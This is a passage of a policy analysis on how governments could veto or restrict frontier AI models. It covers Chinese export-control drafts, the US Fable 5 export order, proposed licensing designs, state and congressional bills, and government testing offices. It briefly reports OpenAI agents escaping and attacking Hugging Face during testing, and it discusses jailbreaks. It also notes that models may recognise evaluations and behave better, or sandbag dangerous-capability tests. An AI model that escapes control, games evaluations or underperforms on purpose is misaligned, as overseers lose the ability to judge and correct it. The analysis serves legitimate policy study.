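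Whether a company would need a licence, and which kind, depends on how the model leaves China. Suppose a company has a model with 3 trillion parameters. It could let foreigners use the model through an API without a licence, as AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports. Running the model on the company's own servers abroad would count as an export but could qualify for an automatic licence, according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026). Installing it on a foreign customer's machines would probably need an ordinary licence.

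Whether China could veto open-weight releases is less clear. The draft exempts technology that is already public, which, according to ChinaTalk, gives developers a reason to publish new models before the rules take effect. Global Times' *China’s proposed AI tech export controls aim to ensure safety* reports that a ministry spokesperson promised automatic licences for later open-source projects, which would let exports proceed upon registration. An automatic licence isn't a veto, but registration would alert officials before a release, and they could later make the licence harder to get.

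The ministry says the controls are meant to stop hostile groups from attacking critical infrastructure. That reason fits the ban on malware technology better than the rules on large models, because a hostile group abroad could still use a large model through its API. ChinaTalk sees the rules on large models mainly as protection for Chinese intellectual property. Safety could still justify stricter rules for weights than for API access, because a developer can monitor an API and cut off an attacker.

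The American approach is nearly the opposite. The June order cut off foreigners' access to models whose weights never left Anthropic, while the framework that followed reportedly exempts open models.

Companies have had to register exports of the listed technologies since October 16, including exports that had already begun. The licensing rules were still a proposal on December 3, when Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer published *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026).

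### The three systems compared

| | European Union | China | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | AI Act, Articles 91–93 and 101 | 2023 rules on generative AI; foreign-trade law for exports | Export-control law; an executive order for voluntary review |
| Timing | After release, except perhaps in an emergency | Before public launch in China; before export, if the draft becomes law | Before release under the voluntary scheme; after release for Fable 5 |
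| Published criteria | Yes, but broad | Detailed for filing; partly open-ended in the export draft | No: the threshold is classified, and the framework was still unpublished in mid-October |
| Appeal | A right to reply, then the EU's courts | Possible on paper, but decisions in foreign-investment security reviews are final | Very limited for export orders; none under the executive order |
| Actual use by early December 2026 | No known restriction or withdrawal | Routine filing; the Manus deal reversed | One known export-control order against models, plus informal pressure |

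The EU has the clearest procedure but the least experience using it. China can intervene earliest, but its published tests focus mainly on political content. The United States has acted against the most capable models and has published the fewest rules.

### Countries that depend on foreign models

The EU can keep a model out of Europe, but it can't make a foreign developer supply one. For most governments, losing access to models is the more immediate worry. The United States and China control about 90 percent of the computing power for frontier AI, according to figures from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, cited in *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026).

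The June order, which led Anthropic to shut off two models worldwide, showed that even allies can lose access suddenly. Customers who bought Claude through a large cloud provider lost access too, because the order bound Anthropic and not the provider. Some businesses lost the models in the middle of a task, usually with no right to compensation. The government's first exceptions went to American institutions. French President Emmanuel Macron warned that European governments could not build on models that might disappear overnight.

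A dependent country could negotiate for guaranteed access. A contract with the developer alone wouldn't be enough, because an export order overrides it. The exceptions of June suggest that an ally could do better by asking Washington to approve its hospitals, power companies and cyber-defence agency in advance, and to promise notice before any cutoff. The ally would have to make concessions. The United Arab Emirates accepted American export conditions and limits on its cooperation with China in return for access to American technology. Washington might also break its promise in a crisis. Woodward and Rogoyski compare the problem to satellite navigation, where even close allies of the United States didn't fully trust its assurances about GPS, and Europe built its own system.

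Hosting data centers gives a country limited control, because an American developer still needs its own government's permission to run a restricted model there. About 70 percent of the national AI projects in the think tank's index involve a foreign partner, usually an American one. The Chinese draft imposes a similar limit. Its automatic licence covers only servers that the Chinese company owns, so a government that wanted an unpublished model on its own machines would probably face a full review.

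Domestic computing power is more useful for running open-weight models, because no foreign government can switch off a copy that a country already has. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that running these models domestically for government and critical infrastructure would cost tens of millions to a few hundred million dollars. The largest models need a lot of memory. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, so its weights take up 1.4 terabytes even at half a byte each.

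Open models are a decent substitute for many tasks but still lag in cybersecurity. In July 2026, British and American government testers tried the open model Kimi K3 on a simulated company network, where a full attack takes 32 steps. It reached step 17 on average and completed the attack once in ten attempts. The leading American models averaged 28.5 steps, and the strongest succeeded six or seven times in ten, though the testers had switched off the American models' safeguards. Defenders can sort alerts and decide which repairs are urgent without the best model, but they might need it to find a hidden flaw before an attacker does.

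New open models may also become harder to get. *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* (Shivam, 2026) warns that Indian businesses using DeepSeek's or Alibaba's models face uncertainty about future releases. There were also reports in July that Washington might restrict access to Chinese open models. Woodward and Rogoyski therefore advise countries to keep their own copies of the weights and the machines to run them, rather than rely on downloading the weights later.

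Building their own frontier model is unrealistic for nearly all countries. A single training run could cost more than a billion dollars by 2027, and a cluster of 100,000 chips costs $3 billion to $5 billion. Adapting an open model to a national language costs only a few million dollars. Because the computing power needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months, a determined government could build a model close to last year's best. That would keep many public services running if the country lost access to foreign models, but its defenders could still face attackers using this year's best model.

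## What would a veto written into law look like?

Most American proposals of 2026 would let developers release a model without prior approval, and some would let officials intervene if the model proved dangerous. A stricter law would forbid release until an authority approved it. By early December 2026, Congress had passed neither kind of law, and no state appears to have one.

Any law giving the government a veto has to create a body that can judge a model and a legal power to act on that judgment. An article in War on the Rocks, an online magazine about national security, treats these as separate problems that Congress should solve. Officials who can test a model but have no power over it end up using tools made for other purposes, as the Commerce Department did in June with export controls. Legal power without credible tests lets officials restrict a model for reasons nobody has checked.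 Courts may also refuse to let an agency make decisions this large unless Congress has clearly authorized them.

### Permission before release

The strictest design is approval regulation, which governments use for medicines. In the United States, a company tests a new drug on people in stages and sends the results to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). It may not sell the drug until the agency approves it. The agency aims to decide on a standard application about ten months after accepting it for review, but the company still can't sell the drug if the agency misses that target.

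*Certified Safe* (2024), a plan for applying this approach to AI, would cover only the largest projects. A developer would need approval before a large training run and again before deployment. The first approval is harder to give because the model doesn't exist yet, so the regulator would have to rely on the developer's plans, security and earlier models. The plan also lists groundwork that governments should do before they require approval for any frontier model.

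*An FDA for AI?* (2024), by the political scientist Daniel Carpenter and Carson Ezell, explains why the approach may fit AI badly. A regulator has to know what product it is approving. Every tablet of an approved drug is the same, but a developer can give a model new tools or retrain it a month after launch. By May 2024, according to *Certified Safe*, the FDA had already authorized more than 800 medical devices that use AI, but a device that looks for tumours in X-rays performs only that task.

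Carpenter and Ezell also doubt that anyone understands the possible harms well enough to attach probabilities to them. Researchers can count side effects among the volunteers in a drug trial, but they can't run a trial to measure how often criminals would use a model to attack hospitals. This is a problem for every kind of veto, but it is worst under approval regulation, because the agency needs a confident answer about each model before anyone can use it.

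### Supervising the company

Dean Ball, a policy writer who later worked in the Trump White House, and the legal scholar Ketan Ramakrishnan argue in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025) that statutes should cover large developers rather than particular models or their uses. They suggest spending on AI research as a trigger. A regulator would look at how each company covered tests, secures and uses all its models. Bank supervisors similarly examine how a bank manages its risks rather than approving each loan.

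This design is better suited to some of the failures of 2026 than a check at release. OpenAI's agents escaped during training and testing, when there was no release to approve. A company also couldn't avoid the law by training several models just below a computing limit.

But a well-run company can still build a dangerous model, so the regulator would need some power over individual releases too. And the law might not cover a small company with one very dangerous model.

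### Licensed private verifiers

A third design gives most of the daily work of regulation to private organizations. Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, set it out in *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020). The government sets the outcomes it wants and licenses several private regulators. Each AI company hires one, which sets detailed requirements and checks that the company meets them. The regulators can compete on price and methods, but not on outcomes, because the government holds them all to the same ones.

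Private regulators can pay well and change their methods quickly, while an agency may need years to rewrite a rule. The worry is that these regulators depend on the companies they judge. Credit-rating agencies had the same problem before the 2008 financial crisis. Banks paid them to rate mortgage securities, and they gave high ratings to many that later failed. Hadfield and Clark would have the government oversee the private regulators and revoke the licences of bad ones. That works best where the government can measure the outcome. It can count accidents per million miles for self-driving cars, but it can't wait for several AI catastrophes to find out which private regulators were careless. Hadfield and Clark accept in *Regulatory Markets* (2023) that the model won't work in all circumstances.

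Ball's *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) proposes a voluntary version, in which developers that joined a private governance body would get some protection from lawsuits over customers' misuse of their models. This version contains no veto, because developers could stay out and accept the risk of lawsuits. A law that made the verifier's certificate a condition of release would give the verifier, a private organization, a strong veto.

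### What Anthropic and OpenAI propose

Anthropic's June 2026 framework combines elements of all three designs. It would cover developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ operations and either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research. They would have to test for four dangers: biological weapons, hacking, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse.

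Anthropic lists four violations that would let an agency act:

1. The developer hasn't completed and published the required reports or evaluations.
2. The evaluator wasn't qualified or wasn't independent enough.
3. The evaluator had too little time or access to do the work properly.
4. The developer's assessment or the evaluator's found that a model poses a "significant risk of catastrophic harm", even with its safeguards on.

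The agency could then seek fines, a ban on deploying further models until the developer corrects the violation, or, in extreme cases, limits on models already in use. Anthropic recommends defining catastrophic risk roughly as California does, where it means a material risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. Anthropic doesn't define "significant", so in the invented jailbreak example, two reasonable evaluators could disagree about whether a 2 percent chance of a $20 billion attack counts as significant.

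One optional safeguard would bar the agency from acting on its own estimate of the danger. This would protect developers from a hostile official, but it could also let a lenient evaluator prevent the agency from acting. Anthropic recognizes the risk of "evaluator shopping" and suggests that the government could rate evaluators and assign the best ones to developers at random. Random assignment seems essential if the evaluator's opinion decides whether the agency may act, but Anthropic presents it only as an option.

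OpenAI has asked for mandatory rules but not for a veto. Its *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, published in June, proposes building a national law on existing state laws, strengthening the federal office that tests AI models, and preparing society for attacks. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), a think tank, contrasts the two companies' plans and notes that the evaluator in OpenAI's plan couldn't block a deployment.

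On September 9, OpenAI's chief of global affairs went further. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026) called for mandatory national rules that depend on what a model can do and apply to "the handful of well-resourced laboratories" at the frontier. The rules would include common tests, independent assessments and incident reports. He also wanted shared standards for when development should slow or stop, and urged Congress to act before it adjourned. But he didn't say that an official should be able to enforce a stop. He promised that OpenAI would stop on its own if it couldn't make a system safe, which its policy already provides for.

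### What state laws allow

Three states had enacted laws about frontier developers' safety plans by August 2026, according to ARI (2026), an advocacy group that wants stronger AI rules. None of these laws appears to let an official stop a model's release.

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. It requires large developers to write their own safety framework, publish it, and follow it. They must also publish a report with each new frontier model and tell the state about serious incidents, usually within 15 days. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation, including when a developer ignores its own framework.

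New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. The version the legislature passed in 2025 would have barred developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes that removed the ban and brought the law close to California's. Illinois's SB 315 is similar. ARI complains that no law in force requires a developer's safety practices to be adequate for the risks. Without that requirement, officials can hardly block a model because its developer's practices are inadequate.

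CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* compares state bills through June 2026 and concludes that only modest ones, close to what the industry already does, have become law. California came nearest to a ban in 2024 with SB 1047, which would have prohibited releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it.

California's legislature passed two further bills in 2026 about the people who check models. SB 813 would create a process for designating independent organizations to assess AI risks. AB 1405 would require AI auditors to register and meet standards of independence. OpenAI supported both, along with two others. The Next Web's *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* reports that Newsom signed two of the four that week. Neither SB 813 nor AB 1405 would stop a release, though a future veto would need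 the kind of assessors they describe. The shutdown power that Newsom's administration proposed in November would have been new in California.

### The bills in Congress

| Bill | What would let officials stop a model | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (Hawley–Blumenthal) | The developer refuses to take part in federal testing | Introduced in the Senate in September 2025; not passed |
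| Great American AI Act | Nothing in its main provisions on frontier models | Discussion draft of June 2026; its frontier provisions developed into the FRONTIER Act |
| FRONTIER Act | A finding of "imminent catastrophic risk" | Introduced in the House in July 2026; its Democratic sponsor is rewriting it |
| AI Kill Switch Act | A serious incident | Introduced in the House in July 2026; in committee |

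A bill from Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, would have the Department of Energy test models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Developers would have to hand over code, training data and weights on request. A company that deployed a model without taking part would pay at least $1 million a day. But the bill, as introduced, doesn't set a standard that models must meet, so a company could still sell a model that did badly unless Congress later adopted the permanent rules that the department would recommend.

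Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released the Great American AI Act as a discussion draft on June 4. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* lists the draft's main rules for frontier models: transparency, incident reports, whistleblower protections, and independent verifiers. The draft would also have restricted state AI laws for three years. According to the law firm DLA Piper (2026), that clause could have displaced all three state laws on frontier developers.

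Their next bill, the House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), goes much further. It would create the most complete statutory veto in any of these proposals by letting the secretary of commerce suspend or restrict the development, deployment or internal use of a frontier model.

It also requires the largest developers to hire a federally licensed verifier. This applies to developers that, over three years, have had more than $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion on AI. At least every six months, the verifier reports to the government and the company at the same time on whether the company's safeguards are good enough. If it finds an imminent catastrophic risk, it must tell the secretary within 72 hours. Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, calls the bill the most promising so far, partly because it doesn't write into law technical standards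 that would soon be out of date.

As introduced, the FRONTIER Act gives the verifier less power than a veto would. The bill fines a developer that doesn't hire a verifier, give it access or answer its reports, but it doesn't appear to fine one that answers the reports and ignores the advice. Unless the danger is imminent, the verifier can do little more than report its criticism to the government and the developer, and the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report.

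The verifier's test is also permissive, because safeguards are acceptable if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. In the earlier example, immediate release had $450 million in benefits, including those to hospitals and banks, against $400 million in expected damage. A verifier that accepted those figures would have to pass a model with a 2 percent chance of causing a $20 billion attack, even though a three-month delay would prevent the attack. The secretary might still find the risk imminent and suspend the model.

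The AI Kill Switch Act is simpler. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that developers would have to keep the ability to shut down their systems and would have to report serious incidents to the Department of Homeland Security within 15 days. The department could then order a slowdown or shutdown, and defying an emergency order would carry penalties of up to $20 million a day. Democrat Ted Lieu and Republican Nathaniel Moran introduced the bill two days after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had attacked the AI platform Hugging Face.

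The bill probably wouldn't have covered that attack. It exempts incidents during structured testing and systems that a company doesn't offer to others, and the attack began in a test of an unreleased model. It also covers a system only if the operator earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. Read literally, this threshold excludes every model when it is new and officials know least about it.

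None of these bills was close to passing. Committees approved 11 AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Any bill that hasn't passed when this Congress ends on January 3, 2027, will lapse. Lieu wants his bill passed before then, but he joins the House Democratic leadership in January, so he could also reintroduce it. Lau and colleagues cite a Politico report that Trahan may advance a new version of the FRONTIER Act without Obernolte, who hadn't agreed to her changes.

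As introduced, the bill would bar states from putting new duties on developers in transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. On November 19 Trahan released an outline, but not the full text, of changes that include letting stronger state laws survive, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Industry groups want a single national standard. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state lawmaker from Utah, objects to freezing state rules because "three years is a lifetime in AI" (quoted in Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). A state shutdown power like the one California is considering might survive even under the original bill, since it is arguably not a rule about transparency, audits or reporting.

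### A procedure for a limited veto

A veto is limited only if developers can predict when officials may use it and a judge can tell when those officials have gone too far. The law therefore first needs a published threshold. The FRONTIER Act sets its threshold at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. The incident must involve a model helping with a weapon, carrying out a crime or cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or escaping control.

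The word "imminent" in the FRONTIER Act restricts less than it seems to, because the Act defines an imminent catastrophic risk as a "present or impending" one, and a risk can be present today even if the attack would come in three years. Congress could fix this by requiring that the harm be likely to begin before an ordinary court case could finish.

If officials are to review models before release, the law must set a deadline and specify what happens when they miss it. American merger law is a good precedent. Companies planning a large merger notify the government and normally wait 30 days. If officials do nothing, the companies may go ahead. Officials can extend the wait by asking for more information, but they have to go to court to block the deal. The same default would work for a model that runs on its developer's own machines, because officials could still act later. It is too risky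 for a very capable open-weight model, because nobody can recall one after release. For those models, the agency should have to give an answer, and a court should be able to order it to decide if it stalls.

The standard of proof should apply to facts that someone can check today, because nobody can prove that an attack will happen next month. An agency can prove that a jailbreak works, that it gives attackers help they couldn't get elsewhere, and that the safeguards don't stop it. The FRONTIER Act requires the government to show "adequate evidence", which is vague. A clearer standard would require it to show that these facts are more likely true than not, which the agency could usually do within weeks. The article in War on the Rocks would put the burden of proof on the government throughout.

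The other safeguards depend on written reasons, because a company can't fix or contest a problem that officials won't describe. In a veto order, officials should explain the danger and what the company could do to end it.

Some dangers are too urgent for this procedure. Under the law on medicines, the secretary of health can suspend a drug's approval immediately if the drug is an "imminent hazard" to public health, but must then offer the manufacturer a quick hearing. In 1977 the secretary used this power against phenformin, a diabetes drug that could cause a fatal build-up of acid in the blood. Orders made under a similar power over AI models should expire automatically, because otherwise an official who doubts an order can leave it in place to avoid admitting a mistake.

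### The Fable 5 order under the FRONTIER Act

On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department cited a jailbreak and ordered Anthropic to cut off foreigners' access to Fable 5. If the FRONTIER Act had been in force then, and assuming Fable 5 was large enough for the law to cover it, the secretary could have issued a provisional order before completing a technical assessment. He would first have had to give Anthropic notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless he explained in writing why there was no time.

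| Date | What the act would have required or allowed |
|---|---|
| June 12 | A written order describing the danger, the preliminary basis, and any correction that would end it |
| June 15 | Last day for the department to send the order to Congress |
| June 22 | Last day for Anthropic to request a hearing |
| July 22 | Last day for the secretary to decide, if Anthropic asked on June 22 |
| July 27 | The provisional order lapses after 45 days, unless a final order has replaced it |

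Under the FRONTIER Act, Anthropic would have known much more on the first day than it says it learned from the real letter. At the hearing, the department would have had to hand over everything it relied on, and the Act makes no exception for classified evidence. This requirement would help the developer, but it might tempt officials to leave their best evidence out of the case.

The order would also have needed to fit the danger. It could have suspended Fable 5 only while a specified safeguard was missing, letting the model return once Anthropic repaired the safeguard. The secretary could still have cut off only foreigners, because the act lets him restrict access for particular groups. But he would have had to connect that choice to a risk of catastrophe, which would have been hard because the jailbreak worked just as well for Americans.

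Anthropic says the demonstration found minor flaws that were already known. If so, the order should have failed, because the act doesn't count information that people can get in similar form from a source other than an AI model, which would rule out known flaws. Anthropic's other argument, that GPT-5.5 could find the flaws too, would have been weaker, since the exception doesn't cover information available only from another model. If officials had evidence that a foreign intelligence service was using the jailbreak against hospitals, they would have had a strong case.

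Yet the act might not have brought Fable 5 back any sooner. The real order ended after 18 days, before a provisional order under the act would have lapsed. No court may review the facts until there is a final order, and the secretary can choose the officer who conducts the hearing. A secretary could issue an order based on weak evidence, keep a model offline for six weeks, and let the order expire without a judge examining that evidence.

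A better rule would require a judge's approval much earlier. Anthropic's framework offers one version, which would reverse emergency measures unless a court upholds them within a set period. In federal court, a temporary restraining order issued without notice to the other side already lasts at most 14 days, with one possible extension. A 14-day limit would have given the government enough time to show a judge a working jailbreak, and Fable 5 would have returned on June 26 unless the judge had been persuaded by then.

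A final order under the FRONTIER Act would have had more safeguards. It would last 90 days, and the secretary could renew it only with a new finding based on current facts. He would have to publish the order with redactions, and Anthropic could challenge it in the federal district court in Washington, which would have to set a schedule within ten days. The court could strike the order down as arbitrary, which courts can't do with export-control orders.

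The act tries to stop officials from going around these rules by making emergency orders the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. This would have blocked the June letter if the letter had cited such a risk. But the rule applies only when officials give that reason. If the secretary cited an ordinary security risk instead, he could argue that export controls were still available to him, so he would have more freedom with a weaker justification. Congress could close this gap by making the act the only route for any restriction based on what a model can do.

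### Would a veto protect the largest companies?

Along with the cost of testing, the work of dealing with an agency can protect large, established companies, which have the lawyers and former officials for it. Delays in approval also help companies already on the market, because their approved models keep earning money while a newcomer's better model waits. These advantages are a reason to be suspicious when the leading companies ask for rules. In August, OpenAI asked California to make SB 53 tougher, which Fortune (2026) described as a break with the assumption that companies always prefer fewer regulations.

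The proposals are meant to limit this by exempting smaller companies. Under the FRONTIER Act, a developer needs a licensed verifier only after passing the multibillion-dollar thresholds, and probably fewer than ten companies have done so. Emergency orders can apply to a developer of any size whose model passes the computing threshold. This division is sensible because a small company's model can be as dangerous as a large one's, and an emergency order costs a company nothing unless it is issued.

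The exemption reduces safety, and will reduce it more over time. The bill covers models above 10²⁶ operations and lets officials raise that number but not lower it. If the computing power needed for a given level of performance keeps halving every eight months, in two years a developer could match a model at the threshold with an eighth of the computing power, about 1.25 × 10²⁵ operations, and the veto wouldn't cover it. Anthropic's lower threshold would barely cover it, and Anthropic also suggests eventually using a test of capabilities instead. Such a test would be better at finding dangerous models, but a small firm might have to pay for it just to learn that it is exempt. The government could remove most of that burden by running the first test for free.

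Verifiers could create a different barrier because, with so few very large developers, each verifier might have only one or two clients and would be very reluctant to lose one. The FRONTIER Act requires verifiers to disclose their funding and requires an annual government report on whether the market is competitive and independent. The Act also protects verifiers from nearly all lawsuits over catastrophes, which removes one of their better reasons to be careful. Anthropic's framework includes the idea of a fund that all developers pay into, which would make verifiers less dependent on any one developer.

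### Could officials use it against speech?

A government offended by a model's answers might be tempted to punish the developer by blocking the model. Leicht's *Locked Down* describes how many people find the likely government interventions almost as appalling as the dangers, and see in them a "totalising tendency to seek control over novel technology". American broadcasting gives this fear some basis. The law forbids the Federal Communications Commission, which licenses television stations, to censor programmes. In September 2025 its chairman publicly threatened action over remarks by the comedian Jimmy Kimmel, and ABC suspended his show within hours, although the commission had issued no order. The show returned within a week.

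A narrow threshold makes a formal order of this kind much harder to defend. Under the FRONTIER Act, the secretary would have to explain in writing how a model could contribute to mass casualties, a billion dollars of property damage or a similar disaster, and a model's political bias falls far short of that.

The greater danger is that an official who dislikes a company could use a real weakness in its model's safeguards as a pretext for a veto, while overlooking the same weakness in a rival's model. Every frontier model has some such weakness. An optional safeguard in Anthropic's framework would have the agency hold equally capable models to the same standard. The FRONTIER Act has no such rule for emergency orders, though a court might find unexplained favouritism arbitrary. The Act also lets the secretary, a political appointee, decide without the agreement of the under secretary for AI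 security. Congress could add an equal-treatment rule and require the secretary to publish any disagreement with the under secretary's technical advice.

These changes would do little about informal pressure, such as a private phone call from an official to a developer. The Supreme Court held unanimously in *NRA v. Vullo* (2024) that officials may not coerce private companies into punishing speech on their behalf, but a company that has agreed to a request is unlikely to sue. Under the FRONTIER Act, the secretary must send formal emergency orders to Congress within three days. Extending that duty to informal requests to delay or restrict a model would give lawmakers a record of the pressure even when the developer complied without complaint.

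## Can a government judge a model well enough, and early enough, to veto it?

Officials with the legal power to stop dangerous models still have to identify them. For that they need access to a model before its release, people who can test it, tests that predict real harm, and enough time. Britain and the United States have the best-known government testing offices, but in 2026 neither office had a legal right to access a model.

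### Two small testing offices

The main American office, part of the Commerce Department, was called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation until the fall of 2026, when it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Its British counterpart is the AI Security Institute, founded in 2023.

CAISI, the American office, gets $10 million a year, about one-eighth of the budget of Britain's AI Security Institute, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). A temporary loan from another federal fund brings CAISI's total to about $15 million. The British institute reports funding of £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff. That is more than three times CAISI's headcount, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. In October the British government promised the institute another £120 million,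 according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*.

IFP, an American think tank, estimates that CAISI would need $26 million a year for basic evaluations and $84 million for everything the administration has asked it to do. The administration requested $27 million for 2027, before Mythos appeared. Since $84 million is roughly the price of one F-35 fighter jet, funding is probably the office's easiest problem to solve.

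Government access to models for testing depends on voluntary agreements with developers. In May 2026 the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, adding to those it had with OpenAI and Anthropic. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reports that CAISI had by then completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models. Developers often supply a version with weaker safeguards or none, which lets testers measure what the model can do if someone gets past its refusals.

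This access has not given the office much influence. It apparently tested Fable 5 a few days before the June order, but Transformer reports that the decision came out of a struggle among presidential advisers and cabinet members, and that the evaluation seems to have mattered little. In April the White House had removed the office's new director, a former Anthropic researcher, after four days. His successor resigned within months. By early November the office had no permanent head, and its officials were informally reporting to the White House. Supporters of this arrangement hope it will bring the office more attention and money, while critics fear that officials will soften findings the industry dislikes.

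Outsiders can't easily check how well the government judges models, given the reported order to stop publishing assessments. Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, wrote to two White House officials about the order in his *CAISI Letter* of June 26. NIST later listed an assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, so the halt wasn't total.

The British institute, by contrast, has plenty of staff but insecure access to models. In September the White House asked American developers to withhold new models from it until US agencies had finished their own reviews. The institute regained access after 17 days (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026, *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*). By mid-October it was testing Google's Gemini 4 Argon, but Britain's AI minister said that a country relying on foreign technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome" (The Indian Express,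 *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*).

### The NSA as judge

The June executive order puts the NSA's director in charge of judging models' hacking abilities, for good reason. Whether a model is dangerous depends partly on what attackers can already do without it, and the NSA knows more about that than any civilian office.

But the director both sets the threshold and decides whether a model meets it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that no outsider can catch a mistake. It proposes that federally funded research centers, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, check the assessments while the agencies keep the final decision. These centers already have secure buildings and security-cleared staff, and they don't take money from the developers. But the extra check would take time, and the government has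 only 30 days.

The law firm Ropes & Gray adds that foreign developers may hesitate to give an unreleased model to an American spy agency. The order also provides no new money, and the Congressional Research Service says it is unclear what resources the agencies will have to build the tests.

### What government tests have found

The clearest results concern hacking. In April 2026 the British institute tested Mythos Preview, the version that Anthropic gave to its Glasswing partners, on a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. The institute estimated that the attack would take a human expert about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all 32 steps, which it did in three of ten attempts, and it averaged 22 steps. Claude Opus 4.6, the next best, averaged 16. In July the leading American models tested alongside Kimi K3 averaged 28.5 steps, and the best of them completed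 the attack up to seven times in ten.

Three successes in ten attempts are consistent with a true success rate of about 7 to 65 percent, so the successes alone would barely distinguish Mythos Preview from the July models. The average number of steps is more informative because it also counts partial progress, and it rose sharply within a few months.

According to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), the institute told reporters in May that it had found major safety gaps in every leading model it had tested, and that it had got models to share instructions for making chemical and biological weapons. The AI Security Institute's trends report describes another group of tests, which measure how well models can do simplified versions of AI research and of copying themselves onto other computers.

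These findings help developers even without a veto. Transformer notes that the documents OpenAI published with GPT-5.6, and those Anthropic published with Mythos and Fable, list several vulnerabilities that the British institute found and none that the American office found. The findings are harder to use as grounds for a veto, because if every leading model has a major gap, blocking models for having one would block them all. An official has to judge how much harm a particular gap would allow, and no test measures that directly.

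### What a test can miss

The simulated network in the Mythos test had no human defenders, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. The result is therefore good evidence that Mythos Preview could take over a small, poorly defended network, but much weaker evidence that it could take over a bank's network while a security team was watching.

A test can also understate what a model can do. Performance depends on the software tools around the model and how long it is allowed to work, so testers must experiment to find the best setup. If criminals later find a better setup, the model will be more dangerous than it was in the test. IFP points out that testers must also read hundreds of pages of a model's written reasoning to see whether it solved a problem by brute force or failed because the question was flawed.

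Other errors make a model look more capable than it is. If the test questions were in its training data, the model may only be repeating memorized answers. This matters for tests such as DualChem, which CAISSI's partner Scale AI built to help agencies judge the risks of models in chemistry (FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026)). Testers need to keep at least some questions secret and replace those that leak.

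The most troubling possibility is that a model recognises the test and behaves better than it otherwise would. In 2025, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 sometimes told its testers it thought they were testing it. When researchers there suppressed the internal activity associated with this suspicion, the model misbehaved somewhat more often in some of the tests, which suggests that at least part of its good behaviour depended on the suspicion. A model could also deliberately do badly on a test of dangerous abilities, which researchers call sandbagging. Testers can make their scenarios more realistic, or retrain the model on the task to bring out hidden skills, but neither guarantees that they see its full ability.

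### How often would a good test be wrong?

When dangerous models are rare, a government using a fairly accurate test can still hold back more safe models than dangerous ones. Suppose developers want to release 20 models a year and 2 of them are dangerous. The test catches 80 percent of the dangerous models and wrongly flags 10 percent of the safe ones. With these invented numbers, the government would hold back an average of 1.6 dangerous models and 1.8 safe ones a year.

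On average, officials then stop 1.6 dangerous models a year (80 percent of 2) and 1.8 safe ones (10 percent of 18). So 53 percent of holds (1.8 of 3.4) are mistaken, and each mistake delays a useful product. The test also misses 0.4 dangerous models a year, or one every two and a half years.

A second test can reduce either kind of error, depending on how officials use it. The figures in the table apply if the second test is as accurate as the first and the two tests' errors are independent.

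| Rule | Dangerous models stopped per year | Dangerous models missed per year | Safe models held per year | Share of holds that are mistaken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One test | 1.6 | 0.4 | 1.8 | 53% |
| Hold only if both tests flag the model | 1.28 | 0.72 | 0.18 | 12% |
| Hold if either test flags the model | 1.92 | 0.08 | 3.42 | 64% |

If officials hold a model only when both tests flag it, they almost never hold a safe one, but a dangerous model gets through about every 17 months. If one flag is enough, a dangerous model gets through only once in twelve and a half years, but officials hold more than three safe models a year.

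Requiring two flags makes sense for a model that its developer can switch off later, but one flag should be enough for an open-weight model.

It is optimistic to assume that the two tests are independent. If the model recognises that it is being tested both times, or if both teams use the same inadequate tools, the second test will mostly repeat the first one's mistakes. A test by a second team with different methods and access is therefore more useful than a second test by the same team.

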